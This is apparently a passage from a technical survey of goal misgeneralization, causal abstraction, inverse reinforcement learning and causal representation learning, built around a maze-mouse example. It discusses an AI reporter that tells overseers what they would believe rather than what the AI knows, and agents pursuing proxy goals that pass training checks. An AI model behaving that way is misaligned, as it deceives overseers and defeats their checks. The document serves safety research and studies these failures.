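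The modeler's four-variable model fails this test. For the detailed model, take the version with W, place the cheese at random on one of the nine inner squares, and let W be 1 in 60% of mazes. τ drops W. Now consider the intervention do(W = 1), which puts a wall beside the cheese wherever it happens to be. The mouse then reaches the cheese every time, while the cheese's place still varies. The four-variable model has nothing that matches:

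- Leaving it alone gives the cheese in only 60% of mazes.
- Setting C, D or X holds that variable constant, but all three vary from maze to maze here.
- Setting U to 1 changes the recorded utility and nothing else, so the mouse still reaches the cheese in only 60% of mazes.

With W included, the model also passes when compared with an even more detailed one that contains the whole wall layout. τ calculates W from the layout and the cheese's place. Suppose the modeler can put the cheese on a chosen inner square, with or without also choosing the layout. Placing the cheese alone translates into setting C, and choosing the layout as well translates into setting C and W. The mouse makes the same choice in all layouts that give the same value of W, so the probabilities agree.

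The result depends on which interventions are allowed. If the modeler may also fix the layout while the cheese lands at random, the model with W fails. In most layouts, some inner squares touch a wall and others don't, so W varies with where the cheese lands, and setting W to a constant cannot represent this. Likewise, all the examples in the paper would stop being exact if more interventions were allowed.

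The paper also proves that one can safely drop a variable that affects nothing else in the model. If the causal graph has no loops, one can also drop any variable that no permitted intervention targets, and treat its influence as chance. This explains why the four-variable model worked as long as the maze generator stayed the same. It stopped working when the corridors got wider, because that changed W from outside. Since a distribution shift can change anything, a modeler who wants predictions about deployment can rely on this theorem only for features that deployment won't change.

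Another theorem shows when averages can replace individual variables. Suppose several heaters warm several rooms, possibly unevenly. If every heater adds the same total warmth across all the rooms, the average temperature depends only on the average heater setting, and a model with only those two variables is exact. Total cholesterol fails as a single variable because its two components have opposite effects.

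Passing the test doesn't make a model a good explanation. Suppose the only permitted interventions on the model with W are setting W to 1, setting W to 0 and leaving the model alone. In a backwards model, U is 1 with probability 0.6, and the mouse goes to the cheese if U = 1 and to the corner otherwise. U and W always agree on inner squares, so setting W translates into setting U and the probabilities match, even though in the backwards model the utility causes the decision that produces it. The backwards model fails once the modeler may also send the mouse to a fixed inner square. The cheese is there in only one maze out of nine, but the backwards model would still give a utility of 1 in 60% of mazes.

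Beckers and Halpern criticize the definition because a model can be an exact transformation of another without being simpler in any intuitive sense. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes their alternative, a series of increasingly strict definitions. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) notes that one has to find ω separately from τ, and proposes a framework in which a single map determines both. The original paper offers no criterion for choosing among several exact transformations and suggests, as future work, a version that tolerates small errors. The modeler would probably want that version, because a realistic summary of a neural network is unlikely to be exact.

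### When the agent's variables and the modeler's don't correspond

Checking the consistency condition requires both models to be written down. In ontology mismatch, one of them is inside the agent, in terms its designers may not share.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a picture that fools the cameras. The AI may know this, so its designers train a "reporter" to answer questions using the AI's internal state. They want a reporter that translates what the AI knows, but they might get one that works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. If people grade only the answers they can check, both reporters get full marks.

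This problem would be manageable if the AI's variables included one for "the diamond is in the vault". But if its model of the world is very different from a person's, even a perfect translator may be complicated, while a simulation of the person stays about as complicated as before. Training that favours simple reporters may then wrongly select the simulation. Christiano and his co-authors propose training methods and look for a case, however unlikely in practice, in which each would fail. They don't prove that the problem is unsolvable, and a reasonable objection is that real networks may learn concepts much closer to ours.

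The people have a concept (the diamond's location) and need to find it in the AI, whereas the mouse uses a feature that the modeler has never considered. A reporter for the mouse could answer every question about C, D, X and U truthfully without mentioning walls.

The same difficulty arises when a single agent changes its model of how the world works. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms at all, and its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes, because designers care about the world and an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents it.

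De Blanc proposes a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that the agent can value a new state using the old state or states it corresponds to. φ can give probabilities over old states instead of a single state. A second map goes from old states to new ones. The method chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, both in how states change after each action and in what the agent then sees.

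The test case is a corridor. The agent believes it has four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The best of ten runs of a simple search gave this map:

| Location in the new corridor | Location in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
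| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal assigns a value of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as it should. A goal in the middle of the corridor becomes less sharp. If the agent had wanted to stand at location 2, the map would assign 1 to the new location 2 and about 0.5 to the new location 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and isn't practical for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

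The mouse's goal also can't be translated accurately into the modeler's terms, because the modeler's states don't record W. A map would have to assign "mouse at the cheese" to W = 1 with probability 0.6 and to W = 0 with probability 0.4. The mouse's score for reaching the cheese would then average 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for the corner, so under the translated goal the mouse should always go to the cheese. In the mazes with wide corridors the average is 0.2, so the mouse should always go to the corner. Neither prediction matches what the mouse does. If the target model leaves out a distinction that the goal depends on, even a careful translation gives a wrong prediction.

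### Natural latents: when a hidden variable is sure to carry over

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask in *Natural Latents* when one agent can be sure that its concepts have a counterpart in another agent's model. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe but explain it with different latent variables. Take two parts of what they observe, such as the left and right halves of the cheese in the picture. Alice's latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

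- Mediation: once one knows the latent variable, learning about one half tells one nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: one can work out the latent variable from either half alone.

The colour of the cheese meets both conditions if the whole cheese always has one colour. Either half shows the colour, and once someone knows it, they can't learn anything more about one half by looking at the other.

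If Alice's variable is natural, it must be a function of any variable of Bob's that satisfies the mediation condition. In the exact case, the two halves are independent once the value of Bob's variable is fixed. If Alice's variable could still take two different values, the left half would provide information about the right half, because both halves must give the same value for her variable. That contradicts their independence, so Bob's variable must determine Alice's. The result also holds under small violations of the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

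W isn't natural with respect to the sides of the cheese's square. Suppose each of the four sides is a wall with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Then W = 1 in about 59% of mazes. Someone who sees one open side still gives W = 1 a probability of 49%, so redundancy fails. Mediation fails too. In mazes with W = 1, the left side is a wall 34% of the time, but only 20% of the time when the top side is a wall. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that another agent's model of these sides has a counterpart for W.

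The natural latent variable depends on which observations the modeler chooses. If the modeler has two clear photographs of each maze, it is whatever the photographs share, including the entire layout. A model that explains the photographs then has to contain enough information to calculate W and each of the other 32,767 rules about the four sides. The theorem ensures that this information is there but doesn't identify which rule the mouse uses.

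The proof also makes two strong assumptions, that both agents predict the same observations with the same probabilities and that they divide those observations into the same parts. A trained policy may not predict its observations, since training rewards it only for choosing good moves. Some systems have no natural latent variables, and where one exists, the function that translates it could be too complicated to be useful. The proof doesn't address whether networks learn natural latent variables in practice, which is an empirical question.

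### Finite factored sets: starting without variables

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts from a set of possible outcomes instead of a list of variables. A variable is any way of dividing the outcomes into groups. A factorization is a set of these divisions, called factors, such that choosing one group from each factor always leaves exactly one outcome. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's.

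Goodman's emeralds are an example. An emerald may be green or blue and examined early or late, which gives four outcomes. We can divide these into two pairs by colour, by date, or by whether the emerald is grue (green and examined early, or blue and examined late) or bleen. Any two of these divisions form a factorization, so there is not yet any reason to prefer green to grue. Suppose that 90% of the stones are green whatever the date, and that 80% are examined early. Colour is then independent of date, but grue isn't, because 90% of the early stones are grue and only 10% of the late ones.

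Garrabrant's approach takes independence to mean that two variables have no factors in common in their histories. The order follows in three steps:

1. The histories of colour and date don't overlap.
2. Colour can be worked out from grue and date, so each factor in colour's history appears in the history of grue or of date. Since it can't be in date's, it must be in grue's.
3. Grue depends on date, so its history also contains a factor that date's history contains, and colour's doesn't. Colour therefore comes before grue.

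Here the probabilities let us choose between green and grue without assuming that colour is the real property. But if exactly half of the stones were green and people examined half of the stones early, any two of the three divisions would be independent of each other, and the data would give no reason to prefer any of them.

Garrabrant's main theorem is that two variables have separate histories, possibly given the value of a third, exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. Inferring histories from data also requires assuming that the independence in the data isn't a coincidence. The theorem covers finite sets, and the number of factorizations grows quickly, from 4 for a set of four outcomes to 1,681 for a set of eight. The theorem concerns independence and order in time, so it doesn't by itself predict what happens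 when someone sets a variable from outside.

The approach deals with one of the problems with W. If the outcomes are all combinations of cheese location and wall layout, W is one way to divide them. It doesn't have to be logically independent of C, because its history can contain both the cheese's location and the walls. But someone still has to list the outcomes. If the list records only where the cheese is and where the mouse goes, two mazes that differ only in their walls count as the same outcome, and no division of the outcomes will produce W.

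## What behaviour alone can show about an unnamed goal

A modeler who has never thought of walls and can't look inside the network can still put the mouse in thousands of mazes and record where it goes. The records would show what the mouse does, but it is less clear whether they would show what its goal is about.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many such functions. For example, Martin points out in *Lecture6 IRL* that every policy is optimal under a reward that is the same in every state.

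Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, even in a corridor of three squares. A mouse always moves right and stays in the corner at the right end once it arrives. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. The mouse's policy is optimal whenever the corner's reward is at least as large as the middle square's, and the left square's reward is no more than the average of the other two. From left to right, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 meet these conditions, as do 0, 1 and 1. So do 0.4, 0 and 1, even though the mouse leaves the left square for one with a smaller reward.

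Ng and Russell used heuristics to choose among the candidate reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes one of them, a penalty on the size of the rewards that favours functions which are zero in all but a few states. In the corridor, this favours rewarding only the corner. It would do the same in the mouse's training mazes, but the cheese is always in the corner there, so the penalty can't separate a reward for the corner from a reward for the cheese. A later method, maximum causal entropy, starts from a list of features and looks for the weights that best explain the behaviour. If the list contains only the mouse's square and the cheese's square, no set of weights can represent a preference for walls.

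More data of the same kind may not identify an agent's goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data. They work out which reward functions remain possible for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, and ask how much the remaining ambiguity matters for what someone wants to do with the reward.

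Some ambiguity about an agent's goal doesn't matter. Suppose one reward gives 1 for reaching the cheese and subtracts 0.01 per step, and another does the same but also adds 0.1 for each step towards the cheese and subtracts 0.1 for each step away. If there is no other penalty for delay, the total of the extra terms depends only on where a route starts and ends, so both rewards rank all routes to the cheese in the same order. The ambiguity between "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" doesn't matter either, as long as the cheese stays in the corner.

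### Flies or small dark moving things

Philosophers face the same problem when they try to say what an animal's behaviour is aimed at. A frog snaps at flies, and it also snaps at small dark pellets moved past it. Either the frog aims at flies and sometimes makes a mistake, or it aims at small dark moving things and makes none. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a state in the frog stands for whatever sets it off, it stands for "fly or pellet", and the frog is never wrong when it snaps at a pellet. The frog's evolutionary history doesn't settle which goal it has, because nearly every small dark moving thing its ancestors met was food.

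The same question applies to the mouse, because a mouse that wanted all cheese but believed yellow squares in the open were empty would behave identically.

Experiments help up to a point. If a frog swallowed a few pellets and then ignored them while still snapping at flies, that would be some evidence that its goal is flies. If it kept swallowing pellets until it was full, the goal "small dark moving things" would predict its behaviour better. But someone could still argue that the frog wants flies and is bad at learning.

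Knowing the mechanism inside an animal doesn't automatically tell us what its goal is about, though some philosophers think it does. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark moving objects, and Karen Neander has argued that the frog represents such objects. Ruth Millikan looks instead at the parts of the frog that use the signal. The signal does its job only if it leads to food, so on her account the frog represents food. Neander and Millikan accept the same facts about the frog's nervous system, yet disagree about what the frog represents. Similarly, if we found a unit in the mouse's network that responds to yellow pixels beside dark ones, we would still have to decide whether it stands for "cheese against a wall" or "yellow beside dark".

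Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and that if two descriptions predict equally well in every possible situation, no further fact makes one of them correct. Both MacDermott and colleagues and Bellot and colleagues build on this idea. Critics commonly object that a network which looks for walls and a network which has memorized an answer for each maze could behave identically in every test so far, yet seem to have different goals. Dennett's defenders can reply that the two networks would act differently in a new maze, so the difference does show up in behaviour.

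That reply is good, but it helps the modeler only if they run the new maze. In untried mazes, the inside of the network could be better evidence than the record of past runs. MacDermott and colleagues grant that if researchers could reverse engineer a network's algorithm, they might learn which variables it is goal-directed towards in a way that holds up when the environment changes. But in 2024 MacDermott and colleagues still considered this too ambitious and thought behavioural methods more tractable.

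### What the behavioural methods take as given

Three methods from the literature on causal models get a surprising amount out of behaviour, but each needs someone to supply the variables first.

| Method | What someone has to supply | What the behaviour then reveals |
|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | The decisions, the variables that the goal may depend on, and the ability to run policies in the environment | How well some goal over those variables explains the decisions |
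| Bellot and colleagues | The variables, the observed utility, and the assumption that the AI knows what its decisions do in training | Which decisions the AI can't prefer after a change |
| Richens and Everitt | The variables, the utility, and near-optimal behaviour under very many changes | A causal model of everything that affects the utility |

The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, used earlier on the mouse, is how much better some utility over chosen target variables predicts an agent's decisions than random guessing does. To allow for every level of competence, they take each average utility that some policy could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. The score comes from whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's decisions.

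Multiplying a utility by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't affect the score. So if the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are only three utilities to consider, which favour cheese, favour no cheese, or are indifferent. The targets must include something the decision affects, but they may also include other things. For an agent that follows instructions, MacDermott and colleagues say that the instruction should be among the targets. The location of the cheese and the walls play the same role for the mouse.

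One experiment shows that the best-fitting goal can be narrower than the real one. In a grid of 4 × 10 squares, an agent had to reach a goal region while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. As the region grew from one square to four, the optimal policy for each size scored lower against the true reward, because succeeding at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. When the method searched for a utility instead, the score stayed high. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like a policy for reaching only those.

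The method can sometimes detect a goal that depends on an unmeasured variable. Suppose an agent cares about something that will happen next week and can affect it only through tomorrow's variables. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's variables as towards next week's. An observer who records all the relevant variables tomorrow can therefore detect that the agent has a goal without knowing what the goal is.

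This doesn't work for W, because it isn't a later consequence of the mouse's choice. W affects both the choice and the score, so X and C together don't screen one off from the other. This is why leaving W out earlier lowered the mouse's measured goal-directedness.

### Bounds on what an agent will do next

Bellot and colleagues ask which decisions an observer can rule out in an environment where the observer has never seen the AI act. Their example is again the medical AI, here treating patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at one value. The "preference gap" is how much better the AI believes one treatment is than the other.

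In training, 40% of patients already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. The drug changes nothing for them, so the AI knows that treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. It has never seen the other 60% at this blood pressure, so it could believe anything about them:

- In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of these patients while treatment 0 cures them. Treatment 1 then works for 40% of all patients and treatment 0 for 80%, a gap of −0.4.
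- In the best case for treatment 1, it works for everyone and treatment 0 for only 20%, a gap of 0.8.

The observer therefore can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of the training patients had had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, even the worst case would favour treatment 1, so the observer could be certain that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

The bounds also apply to an AI that has learned a proxy for the observed utility. The observer doesn't need to name the proxy, only to assume how reliably it is satisfied when the observed utility is. If they assume at least 90% for every treatment and blood pressure, the lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 drops from −0.4 to −0.64, and the one in favour of treatment 0 from −0.8 to −0.82. If they assume nothing about the proxy, both drop to −1, the lowest value possible, and the observer learns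 nothing from the behaviour about the AI's next choice.

This is about as close as a purely behavioural method gets to handling an unnamed goal, but it doesn't help much with the mouse. The mouse gets the maximum score every time it reaches the cheese in training, so the proxy is perfectly reliable there. However, the cheese was never on an inner square, and the bounds weaken the rarer the new condition was in training, approaching −1 as its share approaches zero. The observer rightly gets no prediction and learns nothing about walls. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI knows only which variables will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. These theorems don't cover widening the corridors, because that changes something that isn't among the variables.

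Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour. For instance, Bellot and colleagues show that we can never tell from an AI's decisions whether it believes it treats a person fairly, meaning that the outcome would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group.

### Recovering a causal model from a robust agent

Richens and Everitt recover a causal model from the decisions of an agent that does well under very many changes to its environment. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a hidden switch is on. The experimenter tells the agent that they will leave the switch alone with probability q and otherwise turn it off. If the agent thinks the switch is normally on with probability p, it will guess "on" as long as q × p is more than 0.5. The experimenter then lowers q until the guess changes. If it changes at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, although the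 agent never reported a probability.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, such tipping points determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent is only nearly optimal, weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph, and the recovered probabilities have a small error that grows in proportion to the agent's regret when regret is small.

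The variables in this result are hidden from the agent, but the experimenter has to know about them, because the procedure intervenes on every variable in the environment. The experimenter must also know the utility. The result also requires that the best policy change with the environment's probabilities. The mouse's one policy is always optimal for its score, so there is no tipping point to find.

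Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that we know how the environment works and infers the reward, whereas Richens and Everitt assume that the utility is known and infer the causal model. A mouse that avoids cheese in the open may have an odd goal or an odd belief, and each method has to assume that one is known in order to infer the other.

### Training against the worst maze

One can also try to remove the wrong goal without identifying it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by changing which mazes the agent trains on. They call a fully specified maze a level. A level is distinguishing if a policy can be optimal for the proxy there but fall short of the best reward for the true goal by more than some margin m. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The dangerous case is a small α with a large β.

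Their Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average reward. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than β × m short on the true goal. The proof is short:

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and misses the true goal by more than m in the distinguishing ones.
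2. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal there.
3. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. These make up a share α of training, so its average loss is at most α, which is within ε, and training may accept it.
4. In deployment, it loses more than m in a share β of the levels.

A corner mouse loses at most 0.01 on average if the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of its training mazes. Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues requires that training never separate the goals, but here goal misgeneralization remains possible even if a few mazes separate them. Neither the lemma nor the theorem shows how likely it is.

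Theorem 2 concerns a different objective, minimax expected regret. The aim is a policy whose regret (its shortfall from the best achievable reward) is small even on the worst possible mix of levels. If training gets within ε of this objective, the policy will be within ε of the best reward in deployment, whatever the proxy was:

1. The policy can see the level, so one policy could in principle be the best in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
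2. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels.
3. The deployment levels are one such mix.

If the policy can't see everything about the level, the guarantee becomes weaker by the amount of regret that no single policy could avoid.

In practice, an "adversary" looks for levels with high regret while the agent trains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on random levels in three small games, with α ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. One adversary kept a stock of the random levels with the highest regret and replayed them. A stronger one, called ACCEL, also edited levels in its stock. The researchers estimated regret either from the best reward the agent had achieved in a level or by solving the level exactly with an algorithm.

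| Game | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training worked | Training with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese, usually in the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese, usually on a dish | About 1% | Worked at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

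With exact regret, ACCEL kept working in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, even one random level in 100,000. The failure in Keys and Chests came from estimating regret. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely does well there by chance, and its best result so far understates what is possible. The adversary therefore misses the levels it should choose.

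The results are encouraging for small games, but exact regret is seldom available elsewhere, and the method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds. It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing reward, because one that minimizes reward may keep choosing mazes that nobody can solve, where a mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that seeks the cheese do equally badly.

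### A generator that puts cheese only beside walls

Minimax regret doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, but it does require a space of levels in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the true goal lead to different behaviour. Suppose the modeler now uses a generator that places the cheese throughout the maze, but only at the ends of corridors, so it always touches a wall.

| Trained mouse | Regret when the cheese is at the end of an inner corridor | Regret when the cheese is in the open |
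|---|---|---|
| Heads for the corner | 1 | 1 |
| Heads for the cheese if it touches a wall, otherwise the corner | 0 | 1 |
| Heads for the cheese | 0 | 0 |

The adversary quickly finds mazes that penalize the corner mouse, and training gets rid of it. The mouse with the stranger goal reaches the cheese in every maze the generator can produce. Its regret in training is therefore zero, and even a more capable adversary wouldn't find a maze that penalizes it. Theorem 2 still holds, but it covers only mazes the generator can produce. If deployment includes cheese in the open, the flaw remains and the theorem doesn't apply.

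Letting the adversary remove walls would fix this, because it could then produce a maze with cheese in the open, where this mouse has a regret of 1. In a separate test, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when α was zero, provided its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. The modeler needs a generator that varies walls and cheese independently, even if they never think of "cheese that touches a wall" as a possible goal. This is a good reason to randomize features that seem irrelevant.

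The adversary might even help the modeler discover W. If it keeps choosing mazes with the cheese in the open, the modeler could notice the pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test this, because they had sorted the levels into distinguishing and non-distinguishing in advance.

Other missing variables are harder to randomize. If a goal depends on a belief, such as the Hugging Face attackers' belief about the scorer, the levels would expose it only if they varied that belief, and someone would first have to think of varying it.

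### When the environments are pooled

Research on image classifiers has a parallel impossibility result. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) considers data from several environments, where some features have the same relation to the correct label everywhere and others have a relation that varies. A classifier should rely on the stable features, but *ZIN* shows that it cannot, in general, identify them if nobody records which environment each example came from.

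Their example has two yes-or-no features and two environments of equal size.

| How often the feature agrees with the label | If feature 1 is stable | If feature 2 is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 70% in the other |
| Feature 2 | 80% in one, 90% in the other | 85% in both environments |

In the pooled data, feature 1 agrees with the label in 75% of examples and feature 2 in 85%, in both cases. The full distributions are also identical. For example, both features agree with the label at once in 63.75% of examples. No method that uses only the pooled data can tell which feature is stable. Lin and colleagues prove that, in general, a different set of stable features could always have produced the same pooled data.

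They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. The unstable feature matched the label in only 10% of the test pictures.

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF, which emphasizes examples that a simple network gets wrong | 21.2% | 74.2% |
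| EIIL, which guesses the environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which is given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

A classifier trained on the stable feature alone reached 72.1% and 85.0% on the two datasets. The three methods without environment labels each did well on one dataset and badly on the other. EIIL would look successful if tested only on the first dataset, where its built-in assumptions hold. IRM, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment, did well on both.

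The modeler's records can hide instability in the same way. If the modeler pooled the two sets of test mazes, they would see the mouse go to the cheese 35% of the time and miss the drop between the sets that revealed the flaw in the four-variable model.

Lin and colleagues suggest using extra information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each example. Their method uses this information to sort the examples into environments, choosing the sorting that makes the classifier's features look as unstable as possible, and trains the classifier to do well despite that. The search for this sorting is similar to the adversary's search for the worst maze. Lin and colleagues also derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the extra information for finding the stable features in a fairly general setting.

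For the mouse, the maze generator's version number might be enough, if someone had saved it with each run and the share of walls differed between versions.

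## Learning the variables from data: causal representation learning

Every picture of a maze shows the walls, so the modeler's records contain W even though no variable in the causal model stands for it. Causal representation learning is a family of methods meant to recover causal variables from raw data such as images. If one of them worked on the maze pictures, the modeler could find W without first thinking of walls.

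### Hidden variables and an unknown mixing

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* that most research on causality takes the variables as given. In the problem they describe, a few hidden variables influence one another as in any causal model, and an unknown mixing function turns their values into an observation with many more components, such as the pixels of an image. The learner is given only the observations and has to recover the hidden variables and the equations that connect them.

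One approach is to train a neural network with three parts. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, which stand for the random terms of the causal model. A middle part computes the causal variables from these random terms. A decoder redraws the image from the causal variables, and training adjusts all three parts until the redrawn image matches the original. If nobody knows the form of the equations, the middle part and the decoder in effect act as a single decoder, so even a perfect match is no evidence that the network has found the causal variables.

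The hidden variables need not be statistically independent. Forks and knives tend to appear together, but a useful representation has a variable for each, because someone can take away the fork and leave the knife.

### Why pictures alone are not enough

Suppose the brightness and the size of the cheese vary from picture to picture. Let b and s be their differences from the average, in standard deviations, and suppose that they are independent and both follow the normal (Gaussian) bell curve. Now define two new variables:

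u = (b − s) / √2 and v = (b + s) / √2.

The probability density of a pair (b, s) depends only on b² + s². Since u² + v² = b² + s², the pair (u, v) has the same distribution, and u and v are also independent. On a scatter plot, the change rotates a round cloud of points by 45 degrees, which leaves the cloud looking the same.

A learner that sees only pictures can explain them by brightness b and size s, or by u and v with a mixing function that first converts these back into b and s. Both explanations give every picture the same probability, so more pictures won't distinguish them. They differ only in their predictions about interventions. As with Spirtes's two particles, setting v while leaving u alone changes both of the original variables, here brightness and size.

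In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that the problem also arises for any two or more independent variables that have a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to transform such variables so that their joint distribution stays the same while every new variable depends on every old one. One such transformation stretches each variable until it follows the normal curve, rotates the result as above, and undoes the stretching. So the variables are not identifiable, meaning that the available data can't determine them, even up to harmless changes such as relabelling.

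The theorem covers arbitrary mixing functions, but real images may have a special structure that a method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs assumptions about both its own model and the data. They trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they couldn't pick out the good networks without knowing the true variables. Similarly, one of the modeler's many trained networks might contain a clean variable for walls, but the modeler couldn't tell which without labels for W.

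### What interventions add

Data from several environments can rule out the false explanations, provided that the environments differ in a suitable way. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, by Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), proves this for a simple class of systems. Their Theorem 2 assumes the following:

1. There are d hidden variables. Each is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random term. The causal graph has no loops, and the random terms are uncorrelated.
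2. Each observed quantity is a weighted sum of the hidden variables, with the same weights in every data set. The weights preserve all the information, so anyone who knew them could compute the hidden variables from the observations.
3. One data set comes from the undisturbed system. Each of the others comes from a perfect intervention on one hidden variable, which removes the influence of its causes but may leave it random.
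4. For every hidden variable, there is a data set with an intervention on it.

The data then determine the causal graph, all the weights and the target of each intervention, so the learner doesn't need to know the targets in advance. Only the labels of the hidden variables can still change, in ways that keep causes before their effects. The data can't determine a hidden variable's unit of measurement, so the theorem sets it by convention.

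Squires and colleagues also give a two-variable example that fails because one intervention is missing. The hidden variables are A and B. A is random with variance 1, and B is −A plus a random term with variance 1. The learner observes only X₁ = 2A − 2B and X₂ = 2B − A. The first two rows of the table come from their example, and the third adds the missing intervention.

| Data set | Variance of X₁ | Variance of X₂ | Covariance of X₁ and X₂ |
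|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 20 | 13 | −16 |
| Intervention on A reduces its variance to 1/4 | 8 | 6.25 | −7 |
| Intervention on B removes A's influence, with variance 1 | 8 | 5 | −6 |

A rival model keeps A but replaces B with B′ = A + B, which is the random term of B. A and B′ are independent in the first two data sets, so the rival model has no arrow between them. With X₁ = 4A − 2B′ and X₂ = 2B′ − 3A, it reproduces the first two rows exactly. A learner with only those rows can't tell whether A influences anything.

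The third row settles the matter, and one can recover the variables by hand:

1. Write each row as a 2 × 2 covariance matrix and invert it. The undisturbed data give 3.25 and 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The intervention on A gives 6.25 and 8 on the diagonal and 7 elsewhere. Every entry has risen by 3. An intervention on a variable without causes changes the inverse only in the direction that reads off that variable, so the variable is proportional to X₁ + X₂. Indeed, X₁ + X₂ = A.
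2. The same comparison for the third row gives changes of −2, −3 and −2.5. This pattern doesn't reduce to a single direction (−2 × −3 is 6, while 2.5² is 6.25), so the intervention acted on a variable that has a cause.
3. After that intervention, B is uncorrelated with A. The only combination of X₁ and X₂ that is uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂ in the third row is X₁ + 2X₂, up to scale. It equals 2B.
4. In the undisturbed data, the covariance of A and B is −1 and the variance of A is 1. So B falls by 1 when A rises by 1, as in the true equation.

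The rival can't explain why A and B′ are correlated in the third row, because a perfect intervention on one of two independent variables can't make them correlated. The intervention has to be perfect, because if it had changed only the variance of B's random term, A and B′ would still be independent and the rival would still fit the data.

Squires and colleagues also prove that if even one hidden variable lacks an intervention, then in the worst case the data fit several different models.

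An image isn't a weighted sum of simple variables such as a cheese's position. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the data are weighted sums of the hidden variables. The mixing function can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse, and the causal equations are unrestricted. For two variables, undisturbed data and one perfect intervention per variable are enough, except in finely tuned cases. For more variables, the theorem requires at least two different perfect interventions on each one, and the learner must know which pairs of data sets come from interventions on the same variable. It also assumes that the learner knows the number of hidden variables, that the variables can take any real value and that the mixing adds no noise.

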